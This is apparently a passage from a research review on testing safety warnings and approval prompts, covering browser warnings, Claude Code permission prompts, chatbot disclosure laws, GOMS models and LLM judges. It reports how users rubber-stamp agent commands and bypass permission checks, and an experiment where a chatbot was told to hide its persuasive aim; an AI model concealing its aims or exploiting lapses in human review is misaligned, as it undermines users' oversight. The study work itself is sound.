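Websites have used some of the same design techniques to get people to accept tracking. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments on cookie consent notices with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to interact with a notice at the lower left of the screen. More visitors accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow it for each category or company. Nudges, such as highlighting the accept button, also had a large effect on visitors' choices.

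Google had used similar emphasis to steer people toward the safe choice. In either case, the change in clicks shows that the design influenced people, but not that they understood the choice.

People also respond differently to identical screens. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) analyzed 3,875,758 malware warnings in Chrome. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings for sites they had visited before and 13.1% for sites they hadn't. Attackers can compromise reputable sites, but in a separate survey by the same researchers, people said a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake.

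The effect of familiarity also varied from day to day. For sites people had visited before, the click-through rate ranged from 15.6% to 54.3% over four weeks, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. News coverage may be part of the reason. In February 2013 a compromised advertising network set off warnings on popular sites, including YouTube, and some news outlets advised readers to heed them. The overall click-through rate fell from 15% to 8%, then returned to 15% once the warnings had gone.

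Click-through rates also varied by type of user. Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked through Firefox's phishing warning 34.8% of the time on Linux and 8.9% on Windows, and they suggest that people with more technical skill may be more willing to take risks. An evaluator could tell a model which operating system someone uses and whether they know the site, but would first need data like these to know that such details matter and how common each situation is.

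### When repetition weakens a warning

The browser studies provide only indirect evidence of habituation. In Chrome, the most common SSL error was a certificate from an issuer the browser didn't trust. People clicked through it 81.8% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates were about a third as common, and people clicked through those errors less often (57.4%) and more slowly (about half within 2.7 seconds).

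Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue. Their other explanation is that a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate comes as a surprise. The comparison is between different errors and doesn't follow the same people as they see more warnings.

The later browser experiments didn't find that people heeded warnings less over time. In the August 2013 experiment, click-through rates stayed steady for all ten days, including among people who saw the warning more than once. The new warning that Google released in August 2014 still worked about as well several months later. But most Chrome users saw an SSL warning once a month or less, which may be too seldom for habituation to build up, whereas users of AI agents can see dozens or hundreds of approval prompts in a day.

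### Approval prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading the prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who clicked without looking would approve 100%. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts could be rejecting harmless commands and approving every dangerous one. Evaluators can infer little about over-reliance from the approval rate unless they also know which commands were dangerous.

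Users behaved quite differently when Claude proposed a plan, rejecting 39% of them, so they evidently do consider some of what an agent asks them to approve. But plans differ from permission prompts in more than layout. A plan involves choices the user may have opinions about, and rejecting one may just mean asking for something different. The 39% rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people would catch more dangerous commands if prompts looked like plans.

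Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reported that 62% had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (instructions that run directly on the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The prompt often failed at the first link of the chain described at the start because it never appeared, and better wording can't help someone who has turned it off. Evaluators who test only the prompt will also miss that annoying prompts encourage people to turn them off.

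To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught the planted dangerous command, which makes the over-reliance rate 86.4%. Testers caught it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when they had already seen 50 or more prompts.

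An LLM judge that is given one prompt in isolation can't detect a decline like this, because the prompt is the same the first and fifty-first times a user sees it.

The decline might not be entirely due to habituation. Anthropic doesn't report assigning testers at random to see the dangerous command early or late, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of people. Suppose careful testers catch 29% of dangerous commands and hurried testers catch 5%, whether they see them early or late. If equal numbers of each see the command early, they catch 17% overall. If only hurried testers get through more than 50 prompts, the late group catches 5%. The rate falls by 12 points although nobody has become less attentive. User drift in simulations creates the same problem, because a change in the mix of people looks like a change in behavior. To rule out this explanation for the decline, researchers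 would have to decide at random when each tester sees the dangerous command, and include testers who stop early in the analysis.

The overall detection rate of 13.6% is also hard to apply to ordinary use. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage and may not have known which files mattered. Like participants in the browser lab studies, they may have felt safe and wanted to finish. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Even if developers caught dangerous commands in their own code three times as often, they would still approve about 59% of them.

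Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the results while announcing that automated checks would replace most of these prompts by default. It had a commercial interest in showing that people handle the prompts badly. The announcement gives no examples of the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also omits how often the testers refused harmless commands, which is needed to calculate under-reliance and the share of correct decisions.

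An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands and did equally well regardless of session length. This result is relevant to replacing the human reviewer, but it doesn't show whether a model can evaluate prompts meant for people. Researchers can measure a model's accuracy as a reviewer by giving it commands they know to be safe or dangerous, because the outcome is the model's own decision. Grading an approval prompt is a different task, since the model has to predict what somebody else will do.

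Being good at spotting dangerous commands could even make a model worse at simulating users. If a simulated user caught these commands as reliably as the automated reviewer, we would estimate that the approval prompt stops 89% of them, when the testers stopped 13.6%. To simulate users accurately, the model would have to recognize the danger and also predict that most people would miss it.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

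New York's law on AI companions now requires repeated notices telling users that they are not communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). A notice is required at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. A bill on the New York State Senate's website also required the words "unable to feel human emotion", but they aren't in the enacted text.

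California's Senate Bill 243 requires three-hour reminders only for users known to be minors. For everyone else, it requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required regular reminders for all users.

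These rules leave out many people who might be attached to a chatbot. Someone in New York who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening may see only the notice at the start, and an adult in California who knows the companion is software may see no notice.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, gave his reasoning for the rule in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that people know they are talking to an AI system but start to react as if it were a person, and that a reminder interrupts the process of getting attached. An opinion article in Undark (2025) also called for frequent reminders during conversations instead of a single disclosure.

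In February 2026, public health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against relying on reminders that a chatbot isn't human. The Independent reported on their opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, and UW-Milwaukee summarized their case in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Several studies have found that people who feel close to a chatbot already know it isn't human, so telling them again may not prevent attachment.

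They also describe two ways reminders might do harm. Some people confide in chatbots because software won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder could make them more attached. It could also distress someone who is lonely by pointing out that their only source of support isn't a person. Campos-Castillo added in an interview (Higley 2026, *Ask the expert*) that this might contribute to suicidal thoughts in some vulnerable users.

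These are reasons to test the reminders, but they aren't evidence that the reminders cause harm. Most of the research behind the argument concerns how people feel about chatbots and why they confide in them. If users already know a chatbot isn't human, it isn't obvious why hearing it again would make them confide more. A reminder might do so by bringing the fact back to mind at a particular moment, but then it might also work as Bores hopes, by bringing the fact to mind when someone is starting to forget it.

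The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what an interruption does, and less about what people know. The earlier experiment on posture at the computer is a reason to take Bores's argument seriously, because its on-screen warnings seemed to work just by drawing attention. But sitting up straight is a much simpler response than feeling less attached to a companion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that chatbots could periodically remind users that they are talking to an AI system, but warns that even people who know a chatbot isn't human may respond to it as if it were.

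In the closest experiment since then, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom hold a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a political policy. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both labeling the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for and to hide its aim of persuading people.

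| Notice | Average change in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and persuasive instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made almost no difference, although 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it afterward. In every group, including the one with no notice, 98% to 99% knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label told people what they already knew. A model judge scoring visibility and clarity would probably have rated the label highly, because it was easy to notice and understand. If the evaluator had also asked the judge whether the label told people anything new, the judge might have predicted that it wouldn't work.

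This result supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's doubts about whether reminders work, but not their claim that reminders are harmful. The label didn't noticeably change how warmly people felt toward the chatbot either, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than about 5 points on a 100-point scale. But the conversations were about politics and lasted only two to six turns, so people had no time to form an attachment that a reminder might weaken or make painful. A banner that stays on the screen also interrupts less than a message that arrives after three hours.

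Telling people about the chatbot's aims worked much better. It halved the effect on their opinions and made them rate the chatbot about 5 points colder than people who saw only the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the notice combined several pieces of information, so they can't say which one mattered, and that its effect might fade as people get used to it. A companion chatbot could similarly tell users if its operator benefits when they spend longer talking to it. That would be news to some users, though it might affect attachment differently from political opinions.

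JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's legislative commission on technology, acknowledges that there is little evidence about which chatbot features cause emotional harm across the population. It still recommends legislation, because some users have already suffered serious harm and companies haven't done enough voluntarily. It also recommends reviewing what each law achieves and requiring companies to disclose more information. A review of a law requiring reminders would need data on how people felt and what they did after seeing one.

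## Automated proxies before language models

Software designers used substitutes for user studies decades before language models existed, and researchers have compared several of these substitutes' results with those from real people. One was accurate enough to correct a mistaken forecast worth millions of dollars a year. Others were accurate for only some of what designers wanted to know.

### Adding up the seconds

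The keystroke-level model estimates how long a practiced user will take to do a task. The analyst lists the steps and adds up a standard time for each one. Card, Moran and Newell explain the method in *The Keystroke-Level Model*, a chapter of their 1983 book on the psychology of computer use.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Press a key (average skilled typist) | 0.2 s |
| Point at something with a mouse | 1.1 s |
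| Move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s |
| Prepare mentally for the next action | 1.35 s |
| Wait for the computer | Varies |

Analysts cannot observe the mental steps, so the method has rules for where to put them. Roughly, analysts add one before each new command but none between actions that users perform as a unit, such as pointing at a button and clicking it.

For example, replacing one five-letter word with another took 8.4 seconds in an editor controlled by typed commands (4 mental steps and 15 keystrokes) and 6.2 seconds in an editor with a mouse (2 mental steps, 8 keystrokes, 2 hand movements and 1 act of pointing).

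Card and colleagues tested the model on 28 experienced users doing 14 kinds of task. The root-mean-square error was 21% of the average predicted time. For the four text-editing tasks combined, the error was only 5%, because some overestimates and underestimates canceled out. Olson and Olson's *The Growth of Cognitive Modeling in Human-Computer Interaction Since GOMS* reports that later research confirmed the basic times.

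The test conditions favored the model, though. The researchers told people which method to use, let them practice, and left out the 31% of attempts in which someone made a significant mistake or used another method. They also estimated the 1.35 seconds from the same experiment, although any value from 1.2 to 2.0 seconds would have raised the error to 23% at most.

Predicting which method people will choose is harder. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues describe research by Hammer in which a model that assumed optimal behavior predicted users' performance rather poorly. The model fit much better when Hammer restricted it to the commands people actually used.

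### What the model leaves out about a confirmation dialog

If an AI agent shows a confirmation dialog before it deletes a file, and the user's hand is already on the mouse, responding takes 2.65 seconds, with 1.35 for mental preparation, 1.1 for pointing and 0.2 for clicking. Fifty such dialogs would take a little over two minutes, which is useful to know when deciding how often an agent should ask for permission.

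An analyst using the Keystroke-Level Model has to assume whether the user reads a dialog box, because the model can't predict it. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, counts checking a dialog box before clicking "OK" as a mental step, but adds that experienced users skip these checks and sometimes make errors as a result. Leaving out the check reduces the estimated time for the dialog from 2.65 seconds to 1.3. Even the longer estimate allows only for routine thinking, and working out what an unfamiliar command does would take longer.

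The model can still help interpret data on real people. In the Chrome data described earlier, about half the clicks through the most common SSL warning came within 1.7 seconds. Pointing and clicking takes about 1.3 seconds, which leaves 0.4 seconds, far less than one routine mental step takes. Even with the fastest pointing time in the chapter, 0.8 seconds, only 0.7 seconds would remain after pointing and clicking. Many of those people therefore probably didn't read the warning that time. A slower click wouldn't show that someone had read it, since they might have been looking at something else.

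### The telephone operators

The keystroke-level model is the simplest of a family of techniques called GOMS, which stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. Operators are basic actions such as reading a word or pressing a key. Methods are sequences of actions that achieve a goal, and selection rules determine which method a user chooses.

John and Kieras (1994), in *The GOMS Family of Analysis Techniques*, suggest that such models should aim for about 80% accuracy with less than 20% of the effort of building and testing a prototype. The methods work only for routine skills. John and Kieras list several things the methods don't cover, including whether text is readable, whether a layout is visually good, and whether a system bores or tires its users.

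The best-known field test of GOMS took place at an American telephone company. *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) studied telephone operators who handled collect calls, calling cards and similar requests. The company was considering new workstations for them, and they took so many calls that saving one second on each would save about $3 million a year.

The new workstation needed fewer keystrokes for most calls and displayed a screen of information faster. A simple calculation that subtracted the time these changes saved from each call predicted that operators would be 18.6% faster.

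Gray and colleagues instead used a version of GOMS that represents simultaneous activities, such as typing while the customer talks. They modeled 15 types of call on both workstations, using videotapes of the old one and the manufacturer's specifications for the new one. They didn't observe anyone using the new workstation.

Meanwhile, the company ran a four-month trial with 24 operators handling real calls on each workstation. It selected the operators for the new workstation from volunteers and matched them with colleagues who had previously worked at the same speed. The comparison with the predictions omits the first month, when operators were still learning.

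| | Average time per call on the new workstation | Effect on yearly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation | 4.1 s shorter | $12.2 million saved |
| GOMS model | 0.63 s longer | About $2 million added |
| Field trial | 0.65 s longer | About $2 million added |

The model showed why the obvious calculation was wrong. Call length depended mostly on the conversation and on waiting for the system, so operators had made many of the eliminated keystrokes during time they would have spent waiting anyway. Displaying the whole screen faster also didn't help much, because operators could greet the customer after seeing just the first line.

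The new keyboard even made some calls longer. The key for ending a call had been on the far left, where the left hand could move to it while the right hand was still typing. On the new keyboard it was on the right, so the right hand had to finish typing before it could press the key.

The near-perfect match between 0.63 and 0.65 seconds was partly luck, because the trial wasn't that precise. When Gray and colleagues gave each type of call equal weight, they found a difference of 1.05 seconds, and their published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 2.1 seconds. The model was also much less accurate for individual types of call. Its predictions of call length were off by more than 20% for eight of the fifteen types, and by as much as 63%.

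The model's estimates for the same eight of the 15 call types were off by more than 20% on both workstations. Weighted by call frequency, its estimates of call length were too low by an average of 4.35% on the old workstation and 4.31% on the new one. This is the favorable case of the equation given earlier for simulated effects, in which errors cancel if they are the same with and without the design. The estimated difference between the workstations was therefore more accurate than the estimate for either one. The model also correctly predicted the direction of the difference for 12 of the 15 types.

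Operators' opinions would have been a worse guide to speed. According to *GOMS Meets the Phone Company* (1995), everyone who had used the new workstation preferred it, although it was slower. A reviewer comparing the two workstations might also have chosen the new one for its graphical display and more convenient keyboard.

Gray and colleagues also describe a problem with using a model in place of a trial. Designers see little value in a model that predicts what they already expect, but they have little reason to believe a surprising prediction without data from people. In this case the company had already scheduled the trial because it expected the new workstation to be faster.

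### First impressions and eye movements

Other proxies predict how people judge a screen's appearance. Reinecke, Yeh and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Users’ First Impressions of Website Aesthetics*, asked 548 volunteers to rate screenshots from a set of 450 websites after seeing each for half a second. Separate groups rated colorfulness, complexity and appeal.

The researchers then built two formulas from features that software could measure, such as how strong the colors were and how much of the page was text. One accounted for 78% of the variation between websites in average colorfulness ratings, and the other for 65% of the variation in average complexity ratings. Combined with people's age, gender and education, the two formulas helped account for 48% of the variation in individual ratings of appeal. Pages that looked highly complex were the least appealing.

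These percentages are impressive for a method that doesn't use the page's text, but they describe how well the formulas fit the ratings used to build them and would probably be lower for new websites. The model of appeal also included terms for individual participants and websites, which may account for part of the 48%.

The formula predicted a colorfulness rating of 3.75 out of 9 for a mostly white page with a few bright buttons in the middle, but people rated the page 5.46. Reinecke and colleagues think the buttons strongly affected people's impression. A warning icon or an orange highlight is also a small patch of color on a plain page, so a formula that fits most websites well could underestimate its effect.

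An evaluator could use Reinecke and colleagues' model to check whether adding source links and colored text makes a chatbot's answer look cluttered at first sight, but not whether people open the links. The researchers didn't intend the model to predict usability, trustworthiness or how much people would like a website in the long run.

Visual-saliency models predict where people will look. Older ones calculate how much each part of an image differs from its surroundings in features such as color and brightness, while many newer ones learn from eye-tracking data. Both kinds work best for the first few seconds of looking at an image without a goal. They do worse when people have one, because someone who wants to send an email will look for the send button even if something else on the screen is brighter.

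Saliency models could help designers find warnings so faint that people are unlikely to notice them. But a model whose only input is the image can't account for habituation, and a more noticeable warning doesn't necessarily lead more people to make the safe choice, as Chrome's yellow warning showed.

### Checklists and expert inspectors

Software can check a web page against accessibility rules in seconds. It can find pictures that lack a text description for blind users, or text that is too pale to read against its background, such as an orange label that is barely visible on white. It is less reliable at judging whether a picture's description is useful.

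Power, Freire and colleagues, in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, tested how well such rules cover the problems people have. They asked 32 blind people to do tasks on 16 websites and recorded 1,383 instances of problems. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.0, a widely used international standard, covered only 50.4% of them. Some websites had used the recommended technique for a covered problem, but users still had the problem.

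The study tested the guidelines, not any particular checker, but its results set an upper bound on what a guideline-based checker could have found. A checker that applied every guideline perfectly would still have missed about 686 of the 1,383 instances. Actual checkers would probably have missed more, because many of the guidelines require human judgment.

Such a checker is still useful for rejecting bad designs, because a warning that people can't see won't help them. A warning that passes the visibility check may still fail, and so may one with a good readability score, as Chrome's rewritten warning showed.

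Teams that can't afford a user study have often asked usability specialists to inspect the design instead. Inspectors can report problems that users don't have and miss ones that users do have. Inspectors also disagree with one another, even when they use the same method on the same interface. Hertzum and Jacobsen, who have studied this disagreement, call it the evaluator effect.

One way to measure agreement between two inspectors is to divide the number of problems both found by the number either found. If each lists ten problems and five are on both lists, their agreement is 5/15, or 33%. A language model that found half of one inspector's problems would then do as well as the other inspector, but this comparison wouldn't show whether either list contained the problems that matter.

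The evaluator effect can also occur in user tests, where specialists who watch recordings of the same sessions may identify different problems. The effect is much smaller when researchers choose an outcome that needs little interpretation, such as whether a participant approved a dangerous command.

Specialists' favorites don't always appeal to the public either. Reinecke and colleagues included 20 websites nominated for the Webby Awards, which are often treated as examples of good design. The nominees' average ratings ranged from 4.21 to 6.57 out of 9, and the other websites averaged 4.73, so at least one nominee was less appealing than the typical site.

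### When a proxy can replace a user study

GOMS worked well for the telephone operators partly because their work was narrow and stable. They handled hundreds of calls a day, followed well-practiced procedures and made few errors, since the system prevented many mistakes. The time people take to click through an approval prompt is similarly predictable, but whether they read it is not. Practice makes an operator's speed easier to predict, but it can also make a warning stop working, as may have happened with Anthropic's testers.

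People who have completely stopped reading a prompt may become predictable again, because they approve everything. A proxy that always predicted approval would then be nearly always right, but it couldn't show which new design would get them to read again.

The telephone company also had a measurable outcome, the length of each call, which its database already recorded. Without those call lengths, nobody could have shown that the simple calculation was wrong. For approval prompts, researchers can plant dangerous and harmless commands and record which ones people refuse. Break reminders have no comparable right answer, so if a proxy scores them by how supportive they seem, there may be no observation that could prove the proxy wrong.

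Finally, researchers have to validate a proxy on the same kind of task they will use it for. Reinecke and colleagues tested two older colorfulness formulas that other researchers had developed for photographs. The formulas' correlations with people's ratings fell from 0.91 and 0.95 for photographs to 0.53 and 0.71 for websites, even though both tasks involved judging how colorful an image was. Moving from people's opinions of a warning to what they do when it interrupts them is a much larger change.

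The keystroke-level model could meet these conditions, although it is little more than a table of times and some rules for using it. It predicts only how long a task takes, so its users can't mistake its output for a prediction of whether people will believe a warning. A language model will produce both kinds of prediction, so evaluators have to keep track of which kinds they have checked against people.

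## Model judges compared with people on screens and first clicks

Several research teams have shown the same screens to language models and people and compared their answers. Most asked for impressions, preferences or faults, and one asked where people would click first. None measured the effect of a safety warning. The models they tested came out between 2024 and the spring of 2026, so the oldest are more than two years behind those available in December 2026.

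### The right average and the wrong order

*MLLM as a UI Judge* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with people recruited online. The screens were landing pages, receipts and catalogs, mostly from a collection of professional designs. People rated nine qualities of each screen on a 7-point scale of agreement with statements such as "The UI appears trustworthy." The researchers collected 15,000 responses to 30 interfaces and kept 9,296 after removing rushed, incomplete and duplicate responses, as well as responses to screens that weren't professionally made.

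The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, all from 2024. Each rated every screen ten times, and the researchers took the median.

| | Average trust rating, out of 7 | Correlation with people's ratings across screens |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.34 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.42 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 6.53 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 | 6.37 | 0.40 |

Claude's average rating was within a tenth of a point of people's, but its ratings barely predicted which screens people trusted more. A judge can match people's average and still rank the screens differently. For example, if people rate three screens 6.2, 6.3 and 6.5 and a judge rates them 6.5, 6.3 and 6.2, the averages are identical but the order is reversed.

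The pattern was the opposite for ratings of how interesting the screens were. Claude rated the screens too low overall, averaging 5.10 to people's 5.82, but still ranked them well, with a correlation of 0.85. A developer choosing between designs would do better with this kind of judge, because an error that is the same for every design doesn't change their ranking.

Luera and colleagues also report correlations of 0.69 to 0.73 for all nine qualities together. On average, both people and models gave higher ratings for trust than for interest, which raises the combined correlation even if a judge can't tell one screen from another. Claude's combined correlation was 0.69, while its nine separate correlations average only 0.23.

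The test was also hard to do well on, because people rated nearly every screen highly. Their average ratings for the nine qualities ranged only from 5.81 to 6.34, and dropping the amateur screens probably narrowed the differences further. With 300 to 400 ratings per screen, a gap of less than about 0.15 points between two screens could easily be due to chance, in which case no judge could reliably predict their order. The high ratings made another test too easy, since a judge that always answered 6 would usually have been within one point of people's ratings.

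In a second task, the models saw two screens and chose the better one on each quality. A choice counted as correct if people had given that screen the higher average rating. Claude and GPT-4o were right about 60% of the time and Llama 53%. For ease of use, all three were close to chance, at 47% to 52%. When people's ratings of the two screens differed most, Claude and GPT-4o were right about 90% of the time.

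These two models could therefore have helped a team discard a clearly worse screen, which is roughly how Luera and colleagues recommend using them. Choosing among several reasonable wordings for an approval prompt more closely resembles the close comparisons. Even a perfect ranking by trust would not show what people do, since trust and reliance do not always match.

### Choosing whichever screen comes second

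Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptUI*, tested newer models against user behavior instead of ratings. They used WiserUI-Bench, which contains 300 pairs of designs from real A/B tests, experiments that show different versions of a product to different users. The judge had to choose the design more likely to lead users to the intended action. It saw each pair in both orders.

| | Right when the winner came first | Right when the winner came second | Average | Right both times |
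|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 90% | 62% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 85% | 56% | 26% |
| PerceptUI | 62% | 86% | 74% | 44% |

GPT-5 picked the second screen about 78% of the time, which shows position bias, a preference for an option because of where it appears. This bias could mislead a developer who always shows the judge the existing warning first and the new one second. If GPT-5 had the same bias with warnings as with these screens, it would choose the new warning in 66% of the cases where the old one worked better.

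Asking a model about each pair twice, with the order of the designs reversed, exposes the bias. The figures imply that GPT-5 chose the same design both times for only about 38% of the pairs, and that about 81% of those consistent choices were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent about as often, and about 66% of its consistent choices were correct. A developer could get more reliable verdicts by discarding the inconsistent answers, but would then have no verdict for most pairs.

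PerceptUI did better. Its developers, at the Toyota subsidiary Woven by Toyota, trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on people's recorded answers. For each training example, they gave GPT-5.5 the answer a person had chosen and had it explain why that answer fitted better than the alternatives. PerceptUI learned to produce both the explanation and the answer. An automated procedure then revised the model's instructions over 24 rounds, using the model's mistakes on a separate set of examples.

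The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. A model that judges 62.1% of the pairs correctly in one order and 86.4% in the other must judge at least 48.5% correctly in both orders, but Bougie and colleagues report 44.3%. Still, PerceptUI's average accuracy is well above that of the general-purpose models, and it also beat them on other tests.

One of those tests used people's ratings of website homepages for qualities including trustworthiness, attractiveness and expected ease of use. PerceptUI's rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.70, compared with 0.48 for the best general-purpose model. PerceptUI's correlation fell to 0.57 when it received a generic user description instead of the real participant's profile. Information about individuals can evidently help when a model has learned from data how people with different profiles answer.

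PerceptUI is also cheap once trained. Bougie and colleagues estimate a one-time cost of $200 to $500, then 7 to 25 cents to put five questions about a screen to 20 simulated people. Luera and colleagues paid $75 per screen for 500 human evaluations. But PerceptUI is only this cheap if someone has already collected human answers to train it on. Its developers present it as an early screening tool that doesn't replace human studies or A/B tests.

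The A/B results are the best evidence here that a model can learn something about behavior from screenshots, but the task differs from judging safety warnings in two ways. Every pair in WiserUI-Bench had a winner, whereas a developer's fifty candidate warnings might all be equally ineffective, and a judge forced to choose would still pick one. The benchmark also rewards picking the design that gets people to do what the page's designers want, but an approval prompt sometimes has to stop people from going ahead.

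### Reading the code and using the page

A screenshot can't show whether a button works, so *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared judges that examined a page's code and screenshot with one that operated the page. The study used 654 pairs of web pages and apps, each pair built by AI models from the same request. Human experts chose the better one in each pair or called a tie.

When comparing two pages directly, the best model judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts' labels 70.3% of the time, while a human agreed 84.6% of the time. Always picking the same side would have scored about 42%, because ties were possible. The leading models tested were from the first half of 2025, about a year and a half older than those of late 2026.

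The interactive judge scored pages one at a time and agreed with the labels 60.6% of the time. Among static judges that also scored pages one at a time, GPT-4.1 reached 60.9% and the best model 63.9%, so letting the judge use the page brought no overall gain. One model planned the tests, a second carried them out in the page, and a third summarized the results, so a mistake at any stage could make the verdict wrong. Some plans were too vague to distinguish the pages, and others were so specific that a harmless difference counted as a failure.

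Li and colleagues looked more closely at one part of this work, using 502 checks of whether a page could do a particular thing. The first row below gives their results, and the other two rows restate those results or follow from them.

| | GPT-4.1 reading code | UI-TARS-1.5 operating the page |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 75% | 75% |
| Working features recognized as working | 90% | 70% |
| Broken features wrongly passed | 44% | 19% |

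The two judges had the same accuracy but made different mistakes. GPT-4.1 judged code to be working because it looked relevant. UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate screens, sometimes failed to complete a step and reported its own failure as a fault in the page.

In a safety check, these mistakes have different consequences. Suppose an approval prompt has a "Refuse" button that closes the window without stopping the agent. A judge reading the code would be more likely to pass it, and people would then rely on a button that doesn't stop the agent. An interactive judge would raise more false alarms, which a developer could usually settle by clicking the button. Combining the two approaches slightly raised GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts in the main task, from 65.0% to 66.2% with detailed checklists.

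The model judges made some errors by reading requirements too literally. One request called for a row where users could grade a "Demonstration," and the page had the same row under the name "Presentation." People accepted the row, but both kinds of model judge said the requirement wasn't met, although the instructions told them to accept equivalent features.

The judges also relied heavily on code. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 69.6% of the time when given only the code and 60.6% when given only the screenshot. Adding the screenshot to the code raised agreement by less than one percentage point. This reliance is reasonable in a test that covers whether a page works, since code contains information that a screenshot lacks, but it suggests that the judges may be poor at assessing visual warnings.

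At first, two experts agreed with each other on only 65% of a sample of page pairs, and with the people who had originally requested the pages on 53%. Li and colleagues then gave the experts a checklist for each request, and agreement between them rose to about 90%. The checklists made the criteria clearer, but the higher agreement doesn't show that the experts' verdicts came closer to what the original users preferred.

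### Where people click first

A first-click test shows people a picture of an interface, gives them a task, and records where they click. It is about the simplest test of behavior on a screen because it ends with that click. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) repeated 12 such studies with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 in place of the participants. The original studies came from organizations' real design work and included 3,431 people and 45 tasks, on subjects such as healthcare and transportation.

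All three authors are affiliated with UXtweak, whose platform the organizations had used to run the studies. The company could lose business if models replaced human participants. The authors declare no competing interests.

In the main version, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole sample and estimated how many people would click each part of the screen. Its estimates differed significantly from people's actual clicks in 53% of tasks. In the rest, the estimates may have been accurate, or there may have been too few people to detect a difference.

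GPT-4.1 identified the most popular place to click in 32 of 45 tasks (71%). This is far better than guessing, since people clicked an average of nine different places per task. A designer who only wants to know where most people will click first could find it somewhat useful.

GPT-4.1 was much worse at predicting everyone else. It spread its clicks over an average of 5.4 places instead of nine, and usually put the overwhelming majority on one. It often put few or no clicks on people's second or third most popular choice, and clicked places that people ignored.

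The newer model and the personas changed little:

- GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on spread its clicks over 6.5 places, but they were no closer to people's by the other measures. Its answers to multiple-choice questions about the tasks matched people's less well than GPT-4.1's did.
- Describing the real sample made no significant difference to GPT-4.1's clicks compared with giving it no particular description.
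- Simulating participants one at a time made the results much worse. Nearly all of them clicked the same place, and the distribution differed significantly from people's in 96% of tasks.

Profiles did help in PerceptUI, perhaps because its method and task were different. PerceptUI had learned from people's answers how profiles relate to ratings, while Kuric and colleagues only described the people in the prompt. Age or education may also have more to do with whether someone likes a page than with where they look for a menu item.

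The place GPT-4.1 clicked most often was always related in meaning to the task. When a task contained part of a label on the screen, the model chose the label with the matching words. If the task is "Cancel your gym membership" and the page has a "Membership" menu that only sells new plans, a model that matches words will click that menu, while many people might try their account page or the help section. People in the studies were also drawn to matching labels, but some reasoned their way to a different one. People also misread labels, clicked banners that the model rarely clicked, and looked for contact details when the page didn't seem to have an answer.

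The method may have made the models rely more on labels. They couldn't give accurate positions on the picture, so the researchers supplied a written list of the places to click, with each one's label, type and location. A model could answer by comparing the task with the list, without finding anything in the picture. A test of a warning would have the same problem if it supplied such a list.

The follow-up questions give more direct evidence about noticing, because some of the original studies asked people whether they had noticed a particular piece of information. The simulated participants tended to answer yes, which in some cases overestimated how many people had seen it. Kuric and colleagues don't give a separate figure for these questions, but a model that processes the whole screen would be expected to err in this direction.

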